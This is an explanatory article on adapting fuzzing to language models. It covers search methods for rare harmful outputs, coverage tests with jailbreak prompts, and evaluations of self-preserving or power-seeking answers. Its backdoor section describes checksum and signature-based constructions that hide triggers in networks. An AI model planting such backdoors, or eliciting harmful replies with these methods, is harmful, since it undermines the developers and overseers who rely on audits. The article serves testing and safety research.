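A language model's reply is hard to repeat because the software draws its tokens at random, but a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

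The variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests as a batch, and the size of the batch determines the order of addition, so a user's reply can depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything after that token can then change too.

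The lab rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. On the eight-billion-parameter model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the rewritten software instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Testers who run a model themselves can use such software, but those who send prompts to someone else's server generally can't choose how it does the arithmetic.

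Rounding differences matter more for a thresholded signal than for a continuous one. A neuron just above its threshold on one run may fall just below it on the next. If each of 1,000 neurons independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing its threshold between runs, at least one would do so in 63 percent of runs. A fuzzer that recorded the combined pattern of active neurons would then classify the same prompt as new most of the time. By contrast, a log-probability that moves from −20.72 to −20.71 gives practically the same guidance.

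At ordinary temperatures, random draws cause much larger variation. Suppose one prompt produces a bad reply 1 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,200 replies to each, which multiplies the computation needed for every step in the search. Reading the probabilities from which the software draws is more efficient, where that is possible.

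### Changing one token at a time

A fuzzer that has found three letters of "MAZE" can usually look for the fourth without disturbing them, because each check depends on a different byte. In a transformer, attention lets a change to one token affect how the model processes every later token, so an improvement in one place can undo an improvement in another.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran a relevant experiment, though for a different purpose. They wanted to estimate the probability that a random prompt would make a model choose a particular next token, when that probability was too small to measure by sampling. Two of their methods search for prompts that raise the target token's logit. One assumes that each prompt token adds a separate amount to the logit, so the search can improve every position independently. The other changes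 one token at a time but scores the whole prompt, so it can account for interactions between tokens.

The separate-contributions method did better on the smallest of the three models, and the whole-prompt method did better on the two larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. They give the example of a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Changing either token without regard to the other is unlikely to help, so this is a mild form of a hard comparison.

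The largest of the three models had only four layers, and the prompts were strings of 21 to 34 random tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot responds to a reworded sentence. Direct measurements on full-sized models are better evidence.

### What log-probabilities add

The strongest argument that models should be easier to search than programs is that a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the tester can calculate how changes to the prompt would affect that probability. A program that rejects an input usually gives no indication of how close the input came to being accepted, unless someone adds instrumentation.

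Suppose a prompt leads to a certain bad reply with probability 10^-9, which is a log-probability of −20.7. A tester who samples 10,000 replies has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing the bad one. If rewording the prompt makes the reply ten times as likely, its log-probability rises to −18.4, but another 10,000 samples will almost certainly still not contain it. Samples of this size would begin to show progress only at a probability of about 10^-4, or a log-probability of −9.2, which is more than half of the way from −20.7 to zero. Tracking the log-probability therefore replaces one nearly impossible guess with many small improvements, as the separate checks in the "MAZE" program do, and it requires no change to the model.

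A language model also has a gradient, which measures how fast a quantity changes as each of its inputs changes. Software can calculate it for all the inputs at once by working backward through the network. Wu and Hilton's whole-prompt method picks a random position in the prompt and uses the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would change the target's logit if placed there. It then draws a replacement, favoring tokens with higher estimates, and runs the model to check the result. With 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary and 33 positions, a single backward pass yields estimates for about 1.6 million possible one-token changes. A fuzzer would have to run a program about 1.6 million times to test that many changes, though its results would be exact.

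Wu and Hilton found that this works for events too rare to sample. For each of eight kinds of random prompt, they chose 256 target tokens whose true probabilities, measured from 4.3 billion runs, lay between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method then had 65,536 runs, too few for most of the targets to appear even once in plain sampling. Both search methods gave better estimates than the alternatives, and much better ones than plain sampling.

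Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use an even closer analogue of keeping one correct piece at a time. Their method divides a rare event into levels of a score s:

P(s ≥ target) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ target given s ≥ the last level)

At each step, the method discards the samples that score too low, copies the survivors and varies the copies. This is a fuzzer's loop with a score in place of coverage. If there are nine steps and a sample passes each one with probability 1/10, the whole event has a probability of 10^-9. With 1,000 samples per step, the method needs about 9,000 samples and some extra work to vary them, while plain sampling would need about a billion to see the event once. However, the method samples activations from the end of the network rather than prompts, so it can estimate how often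 a failure occurs without producing a prompt that causes it.

All of these methods need someone to name the target. The score s measures how close a model is to choosing a specified token, and a log-probability is computed for a specified reply. Without a target, the signal is lost entirely. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so any change to the prompt that makes some replies less likely must make others more likely. With about 10^47 possible ten-token replies, a fuzzer that kept every prompt that made some reply more likely would keep every prompt, which is the granularity problem again.

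A tester could shorten the list by tracking only the next token and keeping each prompt that gives any token in the vocabulary its highest probability so far. This search would be undirected and would need only 48,262 scores. It resembles libFuzzer's value profiling, which scores every comparison in a program. But value profiling works because programmers made the remaining code, including its bugs, reachable only through those comparisons. A high probability for the word "Tuesday" has no such connection to a failure. Wu and Hilton also point out that developers could filter out an unwanted token, and that the behaviors people worry about are more likely to involve long stretches of text or actions in the world.

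A broader target helps more because it covers many different replies. Wu and Hilton suggest that a property such as "writes buggy code" could be made precise by asking GPT-4 about bugs in the model's reply and checking whether its answer ends in "YES". The search methods of Li and colleagues at Transluce also start from a behavior that a person has described, as does the smoother score from *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a mathematical lower bound on the behavior's probability. A vague question such as "Is there anything wrong with this reply?" would cover still more failures, but only those the judge recognizes as wrong would raise the score.

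### Backdoors and checksums

Specifying a target output is not always enough to find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number. The probability of a particular hash is easy to estimate, because the outputs behave like random numbers and each has a probability of about 2^-256. But no known method can feasibly find an input that produces that hash.

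A dishonest developer could exploit the same difficulty. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a backdoor, so that anyone who knows its secret can get whatever answer they want by making small changes to an application. On all other applications, the network behaves like an honestly trained one.

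Their simplest construction is a kind of checksum:

1. Divide the numbers in the input into n groups.
2. In each group, count the numbers that are not negative, and note whether the count is odd or even.
3. Compare the n results with a secret list of n odd-or-even values.
4. If all n match, ignore the original network and give the answer encoded in the sign of one chosen input number. Otherwise, use the original network.

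A random input has a 2^-n chance of triggering the backdoor, which for n = 2,048 is about 1 in 10^616. Someone who knows the list can trigger the backdoor from any input by changing the sign of one number in each group that doesn't match, plus the sign that encodes the answer.

The final step, combining the n results into one yes or no, poses the same sort of obstacle as a program that compares "MAZE" in one piece. The output is the same whether 2,047 groups are correct or none are. A tester who could see the groups separately would need at most 2,048 changes, just as laf-intel's transformation lets a fuzzer search for a word letter by letter. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore acknowledge that examining this network's structure can reveal the backdoor and how to use it.

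A second construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature. The developer has a secret key that produces signatures, and the network contains a public key that can only verify them. The backdoor activates when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Even a tester who can read the entire network cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original, unless the signature scheme is breakable.

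REDQUEEN can copy a PNG file's correct checksum from the running program's memory, but a network whose backdoor verifies a signature never calculates the correct signature, so there is nothing to copy. Testers who located this check could still force it to pass, as REDQUEEN does with checksums, and observe what the backdoor does, but they would not learn which inputs trigger it.

In a further construction, even a tester with the complete weights and the training data cannot tell whether a backdoor exists. The developer follows the normal training procedure but chooses the random starting numbers dishonestly. The proof assumes that certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which also underlie some modern encryption, are hard to solve. It applies to networks with one hidden layer trained in a particular way, not to transformers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated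 Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to any training method that ends by scrambling the network's code so that nobody can interpret it, and shows how similar backdoors could work in language models.

No feedback signal can guide an efficient search to the trigger of a signature backdoor, because that search could also forge signatures. The same limit applies to fuzzing, since a program can verify a signature before running its faulty code. But these backdoors are designed to be hard to find. Accidental failures from training have no cryptographic protection, and a backdoor planted by ordinary training may respond to inputs that only partly match its trigger.

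## Experiments with neuron coverage

In 2017, researchers began testing neural networks by treating neurons like branches in a program. They measured how many neurons a set of inputs turned on, then searched for inputs that would increase that number. Most early experiments used image classifiers, such as networks that read handwritten digits. Later groups have repeated the experiments on language models.

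### Rules for counting neurons

The original rule comes from Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one input) / (all neurons)

Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, and a tester runs four inputs.

| Input | Output of A | Output of B |
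|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, input 1 covers neuron B and input 2 covers neuron A, so coverage reaches 100 percent after two inputs. Input 3 is the first to turn on both neurons together, but it doesn't increase coverage.

Neuron coverage can rise almost as quickly in real networks. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a test in which 25 random images covered close to 100 percent of the neurons in a digit classifier. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold, however. At a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 images in the standard test set covered only 58 to 84 percent of the neurons in each of three digit classifiers.

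One threshold for every neuron is also a poor fit, because neurons differ in their usual range. A neuron that never outputs more than 0.3 can't be covered at 0.5. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, therefore ran the training data through the network, recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output, and divided that range into k equal intervals:

interval coverage = (intervals that at least one input lands in) / (k × number of neurons)

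If A and B both stayed between 0 and 1 during training and k is 5, the four inputs land in three of A's intervals and three of B's, so coverage is 6 out of 10. Input 4 also pushes A to 1.3, outside its training range. Two more criteria count such excursions:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their maximum + neurons pushed below their minimum) / (2 × number of neurons)

strong activation coverage = (neurons pushed above their maximum) / (number of neurons)

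In the example these are 1/4 and 1/2.

Ma and colleagues also looked at which neurons are the most active in each layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have ranked among the k most active in their layer on at least one input. With k = 1, B ranks first on input 1 and A on the other three, so coverage is 100 percent. A top-k pattern is the combination of top-ranked neurons across all layers, and the second measure is the number of distinct patterns. With k = 1, a single layer of two neurons allows two patterns, and ten such layers allow 1,024. On a digit classifier with 52 neurons, 10,000 images produced only 76 top-1 patterns, so most images repeated a pattern already seen. On an image classifier with about 16,000 neurons, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999, so almost every photograph counted as new.

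Odena and Goodfellow used distance instead of counting. Their fuzzer, TensorFuzz, treats the neurons' outputs on an input as a point in space, and keeps the input if

distance to the nearest stored point > L

With L = 0.5, the fuzzer keeps all four inputs in the example, including input 3, which lies 0.65 from its nearest neighbor. It would discard a fifth input with outputs 0.85 and 0.85, because that input lies 0.05 from input 3. The tester has to choose L and the layers to record by trial and error.

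Odena and Goodfellow tried this on a digit classifier in which they had deliberately left a numerical flaw. The classifier was 98 percent accurate, and no image in the dataset triggered the flaw, but the fuzzer quickly found inputs that did. This failure resembles a crash because the network outputs an invalid number that any program can detect.

### Adding coverage to a directed search

DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. It changes an image step by step, following the gradient of a score:

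score = (other networks' probabilities for the original label) − λ₁ × (one chosen network's probability for it) + λ₂ × (output of a neuron not yet covered)

The terms with the label probabilities form a directed score, and the last term rewards neuron coverage. Setting λ₂ to 0 removes the coverage term, which shows what coverage adds. In three trials, each starting from 2,000 digit images, the search found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements without the coverage term, and 776, 680 and 658 with it.

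Pei and colleagues argue that the raw count is a poor measure, because a search can find many small variations on one error. They report that the coverage term made the images more diverse, but they measure diversity as the average distance between each generated image and its starting image. A larger distance shows that the search changed the images more, but not that it exposed a wider range of errors.

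Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, found a similar drawback. They modified established methods for producing adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to make a network give a wrong answer) by adding a term that raised neuron coverage. In most of their setups, higher coverage was associated with fewer errors, inputs that were less natural, and a more uneven mix of predicted classes.

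*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes another comparison, in which Yan and colleagues found that the coverage-driven method DeepHunter was less effective than projected gradient descent. Projected gradient descent repeatedly changes an input in the direction that most increases the network's error. Retraining networks on DeepHunter's inputs raised coverage without a matching rise in quality.

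All three comparisons test coverage against a search that has a definition of a wrong answer and can calculate how to move toward one. In that setting, trying to activate idle neurons diverts effort from a better signal. The results are weaker evidence about searches with no target, where code coverage is most useful.

Ma and colleagues found more favorable evidence. When they added adversarial examples to the ordinary test images, coverage rose on most of their criteria. On one digit classifier, boundary coverage rose from 9.1 to 16.2 percent and the number of top-1 patterns from 787 to 1,395. But the added examples also doubled the test set to 20,000 images, and more images of any kind would have raised coverage somewhat.

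*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raises a more basic objection. Adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that these criteria define, so testers can find them without reaching unvisited parts of it. On this view, earlier successes probably came from searching for errors, and the high coverage was incidental. One way to check is to add inputs that have been altered in the same way but that the network still handles correctly.

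### Errors against harmless noise

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran that control on language models. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which read a text and label it; GPT-2 and LLaMA, which write one token at a time; and T5, which reads a whole text and then writes. The models have 12 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, translating and summarizing.

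The team tested seven criteria. Four are neuron coverage, interval coverage, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. Another measures how widely the neurons in a layer vary, separately and together:

covariance score = sum of |covariance of neuron i and neuron j| over all pairs i, j in a layer, added up over the layers

If two inputs give neurons A and B the outputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), each neuron has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25, so the absolute values of the four entries in the covariance matrix add up to a score of 1. Adding a third input with outputs (0.5, 0.5) lowers the score to 0.67. A variant avoids such drops by ignoring any input that would reduce the score, but its result then depends on the order of the inputs.

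The last criterion looks at links between neurons in neighboring layers:

causal coverage = (links that the test data reveal) / (all links)

If neuron A feeds into neuron B, the link between them counts as covered when B's output changes along with A's across the test inputs, after a correction for other neurons that change at the same time. If A's output never changes, the link can't be detected from the test data.

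The team started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They made 5,000 noisy versions, with character or word changes that did not affect the model's answer, and 5,000 adversarial versions, with changes that flipped it. In one pair of questions, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" produced a wrong answer.

Some criteria were useless because the 5,000 original texts left almost no neurons for the errors to cover. The originals covered 100 percent of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9 percent at 0.5. At 0.75, they covered 83 percent, and the errors raised this to about 86 percent.

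Criteria with more room left responded strongly, but to noise as well as to errors. For the models that write one token at a time, the scores rose by these amounts, in points out of 100. (The covariance scores aren't percentages, but they are on a similar scale.)

| Criterion | Added by noise | Added by errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Interval coverage, 100 intervals | 3.8 | 4.2 |
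| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Covariance score | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Covariance score, order-dependent variant | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Across all three types of model and every setting, noise in the form of harmless typing mistakes added 4.6 points on average, and errors added 4.8. Ren and colleagues put the difference at about 0.3 points. It is probably not pure chance, since the errors' lead was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 cases they could test. But the increase from noise was still about 95 percent as large as the increase from errors.

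In the table, neuron coverage at the highest threshold did best, with error-causing inputs adding twice as much coverage as random noise. Even this difference may be partly an artifact. If an attack has to alter more words than random noise does, the extra alterations alone would raise coverage.

The boundary criteria show why novelty isn't enough. The original texts covered less than half of what these criteria count, and an altered text often adds something new. But a neuron that exceeds its training maximum only passes a larger number into the same multiplications as before, whereas a new edge in a program leads to code that no earlier input has run. Unfamiliar spelling can push a neuron past its maximum, and the model's answer usually stays right.

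Ren and colleagues may also have missed some useful events because they averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens of the text. If a neuron outputs 10 on one token and 0 on the other 127, the average is 0.08, below every threshold they used. Averaging could easily hide a failure that depends on one word. They suggest trying selected tokens or layers and looking at the intermediate values inside attention. Others propose replacing neurons with learned internal features.

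### Paraphrases and unusual prompts

A good signal should also ignore prompts that only reword earlier ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested whether coverage criteria do this on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They left out the interval and boundary criteria because finding each neuron's range would require running the training data through the model again. Storing the activations for 8,000 queries, which they estimated to be 0.0002 percent of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes.

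The experiment started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of questions already in the set or 500 prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the average increase in each criterion, measured on the attention layers.

| Criterion | 500 paraphrases | 500 attack prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-10 neuron coverage | 7.5% | 17.4% |
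| Top-1 patterns | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz distance | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| Covariance score | 2.8% | 44.0% |

Adding 500 prompts to the original 1,500 increased the number of prompts by a third and the number of patterns by 33 percent, so almost every added prompt counted as new, whether or not it repeated an old question. A fuzzer using this signal would keep almost every input.

The distance and covariance averages combine results that differ widely between models. Attack prompts raised the covariance score by 109 percent on the smallest model and by 5 percent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. On Llama-2, the distance score rose almost as much for paraphrases (24.9 percent) as for attack prompts (25.3 percent). The distance criterion needs a value of L for each model, and the team used settings from 5 to 1,000.

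Plain neuron coverage and top-10 coverage separated ordinary prompts from attack prompts on all four models, so Zhou and colleagues recommend them. This result is more favorable to neuron coverage than Ren and colleagues' noise test, but the test was easier because attack prompts differ from everyday questions in wording and format as well as in their effect on the model. The experiment included no strange but harmless prompts, so it can't show which of these differences changed coverage. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they suggest that the attack prompts' unusual templates and instructions may partly explain why models without safety training also showed a clear difference between the two kinds of prompt.

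### Measuring the variety of a test set

The strongest argument for neuron coverage is that it measures how varied a set of inputs is. Pei and colleagues compared which neurons pairs of images activated in a digit classifier with 268 neurons. A typical image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

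Ren and colleagues found the same on language models. On BERT, at a threshold of 0.75, 2,500 texts from one category covered 59 percent of the neurons. Adding 2,500 more from the same category raised coverage to 67.5 percent, while adding 2,500 from another category raised it to 83 percent. Across all models and criteria for classification, the coverage of the three sets followed the expected order in 30 of 33 cases.

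They also took a small part of the original texts and padded it with lightly altered copies. A set of 5,000 different texts should score highest, a larger padded set next, and a padded set of 5,000 lowest. The criteria ranked the three sets correctly in about 80 percent of 55 comparisons, compared with one in six for random guessing. Most of the errors came from the covariance scores and from thresholds so low that coverage saturated.

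A team that can label only a few thousand texts could use coverage to choose a balanced selection, as Ren and colleagues suggest. Low coverage could also be a sign that a test set consists of near-copies. When the categories are known, though, counting the texts in each one is simpler and takes less work. And because coverage measures variety, a tester can't use it to determine which of two equally unfamiliar prompts is closer to a failure.

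### Letting coverage choose what to mutate

The noise test used coverage to measure a finished test set. Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search, starting with 1,000 texts and applying mutations that swapped in synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words. The baseline mutated the starting texts at random. The guided versions also saved mutated texts that raised coverage and mutated them again. Each version generated 10,000 texts for the classification tasks.

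| Signal | Texts that caused errors | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 (15.89%) | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 (16.04%) | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 (18.15%) | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 (18.01%) | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 (20.45%) | 265 seconds |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors than random mutation, a difference well within chance. The combined signal found 456 more, a 29 percent gain that is probably too large to be chance. On translation and summarization, random mutation lowered the models' score for matching a reference text by 7.11 percent, and the combined signal lowered it by 10.65 percent. The combined run took about 2.1 hours.

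The gain is evidence that guidance can help, but coverage may not be the cause. Saved texts go back into the queue and accumulate changes, and a text with several changes is more likely to confuse a model than a text with one. A fairer baseline would save the same number of mutated texts at random and mutate those again. If it found as many errors, the benefit would come from the accumulated changes and not from the choice of which texts to keep.

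Random mutation would probably have found more errors than the guided run in the same computing time. It would need about 12,900 texts to find 2,045 errors, 2,900 more than the guided run used. If guidance added the 265 seconds, it saves time only when the model handles fewer than about 11 texts a second. The eight-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab timed could write 38 replies a second, and labeling a short text takes far less computation than writing a reply.

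Coverage is mainly useful for saving partial progress toward rare failures. This experiment barely tested that, because about one random mutation in six already caused an error. A better experiment would use a failure that needs several rare features in one prompt, and check whether a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage saves prompts that have some of them.

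## Measurements of how behavior changes with the prompt

Fuzzing relies on the assumption that small changes to a saved input will mostly produce similar behavior and occasionally behavior closer to a failure. Researchers can test whether this holds for language models without running a search, by scoring many prompts and comparing the scores of similar ones.

### Smooth and rugged landscapes

In 1932 the biologist Sewall Wright compared an organism's possible genotypes to points on a map, with each point's height showing the genotype's fitness. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) traces the term "fitness landscape" to this comparison. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) defines a landscape as a set of candidate solutions, a rule for which candidates are neighbors, and a score for each candidate.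 For a language model, the candidates can be prompts, neighbors can be prompts that differ by one word, and the score can be the percentage of replies that fail.

Suppose eight prompts, A to H, are in a row, and each differs from the next by one word. The two landscapes below contain the same eight scores in a different order.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
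| Smooth | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Rugged | 30 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 50 |

A search that starts at E and always moves to the better neighbor reaches 80 on the smooth landscape. On the rugged one, it moves to F and stops there at 60 because both neighbors score lower, although B scores 80.

Autocorrelation measures the difference:

autocorrelation = average of (score − mean) × (next score − mean) / variance

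Both rows have a mean of 45 and a variance of 525. In the smooth row, the first product is (10 − 45) × (20 − 45) = 875 and the seven products average 375, so the autocorrelation is 375/525, or 0.71. In the rugged row, the products average about −4, so the autocorrelation is −0.01. A value near 1 means that a prompt's score predicts its neighbors' scores well, and a value near 0 means that it doesn't predict them. The correlation length, −1/ln(autocorrelation), converts this to a distance, which is about three steps in the smooth row.

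Autocorrelation is undefined on a plateau because its formula divides by the variance, which is zero if, for example, a model never fails on any of a thousand prompts. Counting bad replies gives such a plateau when the failure is rare, much as counting crashes does for the single-check "MAZE" program. The log-probability of a chosen bad reply may still change with the prompt.

### Two sets of prompts for one task

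Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, measured autocorrelation for Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. The model had to say whether a statement contained an error, such as dating most of the Great Wall to the Tang Dynasty instead of the Ming. The test used 100 pairs of correct and faulty statements in ten categories, from spelling to physics, and another Llama 3.2 model graded the answers. A prompt's score was the model's accuracy with that prompt. Hintze measured the distance between prompts with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

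The study compared two sets of prompts. The template set used one sentence that told the model to check the statement and pay attention to certain kinds of error. Filling in the sentence with every combination of the ten categories gave 2^10 = 1,024 prompts. The varied set came from a form of novelty search. A program rewrote a saved prompt 1,000 times, and once its store was full, it kept a rewrite only if the rewrite was further from its ten nearest neighbors than the least novel stored prompt was from its own.

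The template set looked smooth, with autocorrelation declining steadily as prompts got further apart. The varied set looked rugged, because the closest prompts had poorly correlated scores and the correlation peaked at a distance of about 0.3 before declining. Nearly all of the ten error categories showed this peak.

Hintze also simulated a person tinkering with a bad prompt. He ran 100 random walks from each of the 50 worst prompts in a set, with a fixed limit on the distance between one prompt and the next, and recorded the best accuracy reached on each walk. In the template set, the average best accuracy rose from 0.458 to 0.61 with steps of 0.063 or less. In the varied set, it stayed near 0.086 until the limit reached 0.4 to 0.5, then jumped to about 0.54.

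Most of this contrast probably comes from how far apart the prompts were. Distances ranged from 0.002 to 0.385 in the template set and from 0.102 to 1.225 in the varied set, which novelty search had spread out. A walk through the varied set with steps shorter than 0.102 therefore ends where it started, whether or not the surrounding landscape is smooth. Making small edits to each varied prompt and scoring the results would show whether it is smooth.

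The evidence for smoothness is also weak. Nearly all the template prompts scored around 0.5, about what guessing would achieve when half the statements are correct. An accuracy measured on 200 statements has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of a few dozen equally good prompts would score about 7 points above average by luck alone. That could explain much of the improvement in the walks.

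*SAGE* (2026), which presents an automatic prompt optimizer, reports a second measurement. It fits the curve

autocorrelation at distance d = e^(−d/a)

to the scores of prompts that its search had kept. A larger a means a smoother landscape. On FiNER, a test of labeling financial text, a was 0.66. On two other tasks it was 0.17 to 0.18. Prompts 0.1 apart would therefore have a correlation of 0.86 on FiNER and about 0.56 on the other two. These figures rest on 58 to 96 prompts per task, all of them good enough for the search to keep, so they describe the landscape around good prompts only.

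*SAGE* doesn't calculate autocorrelation directly because doing so gives falsely negative values when prompts fall into clusters with different average scores. The score distribution for Hintze's varied prompts had several peaks, so clusters may have distorted that result too. Both studies also measured accuracy over many test questions, which may change more gradually than the chance of one particular failure.

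### Rewording and reformatting

A larger body of work measures how much answers change when only the wording or layout of a prompt changes. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt included more worked examples. A format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another, so a fuzzer could not assume that a format that helped one model would help another.

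More recent figures vary widely. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. It also cites a test of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking. In *KairosAgent* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, rewording the tool-use instructions changed accuracy by at most 1.95 points. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), where models simulate participants in psychology experiments, paraphrasing moved scores by up to 13.3 points, but changing the design of the simulated participant moved them more in every comparison.

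Some of the largest gaps may come from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) put the same questions from seven tasks inside different wrappers (the fixed text around a question) and calculated the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. It also calculated this gap for the share of answers that the scoring software could read.

| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in readable answers |
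|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 points | 97 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55 points | 74 points |
| Mistral-7B | 22 points | 28 points |

The scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong. On a typical task, Phi-4 gave readable answers to almost every question with one wrapper and almost none with another, so its score changed more because of layout than knowledge. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites evidence that model rankings agree across prompt templates again when a language model judges the answers. A fuzzer with a crude check for failure would save prompts just because they produced odd layouts.

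Random sampling doesn't explain all of the variation. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from experimental data, and two similarly worded prompts led to different selections even when repeated runs of each prompt gave nearly identical results. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference may have been a reasonable response to the instructions.

The gap between the best and worst prompt also grows as testers try more prompts. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a steadier measure, the average difference between all pairs of prompts for the same question. With 12 templates there are 66 pairs. If 11 templates give the right answer and one doesn't, 11 pairs differ and the score is 0.17. If six are right and six wrong, 36 pairs differ and the score is 0.55, although the gap between best and worst is the same in both cases.

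Neither measure accounts for which prompts are close to each other. The smooth and rugged rows in the earlier example both have a 70-point gap and the same average difference between pairs. A high sensitivity score shows that rewording can change the outcome, which a search needs, but not that a search could reach a different outcome gradually.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Jones and colleagues measured how the chance of producing a failure varies among prompts that have not yet produced one. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make it. They then computed each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behavior. In most tests, this was the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a key word in it.

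They found that the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

for some constants c and b. To estimate the constants, they take the ten highest probabilities in a test set, plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of how rare each one is, and fit a straight line. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the top prompt in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the rule predicts that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The top prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the top prompt in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

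The team used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

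The rule also worked when the unwanted behavior was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Its predictions of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

These results support the idea that progress can be measured before any prompt causes a failure, since prompts that all seem harmless can differ by orders of magnitude in their probability of causing one. But the prompts were independent samples, so the results don't show whether similar prompts have similar probabilities, or whether rewording the best prompt would produce another good one.

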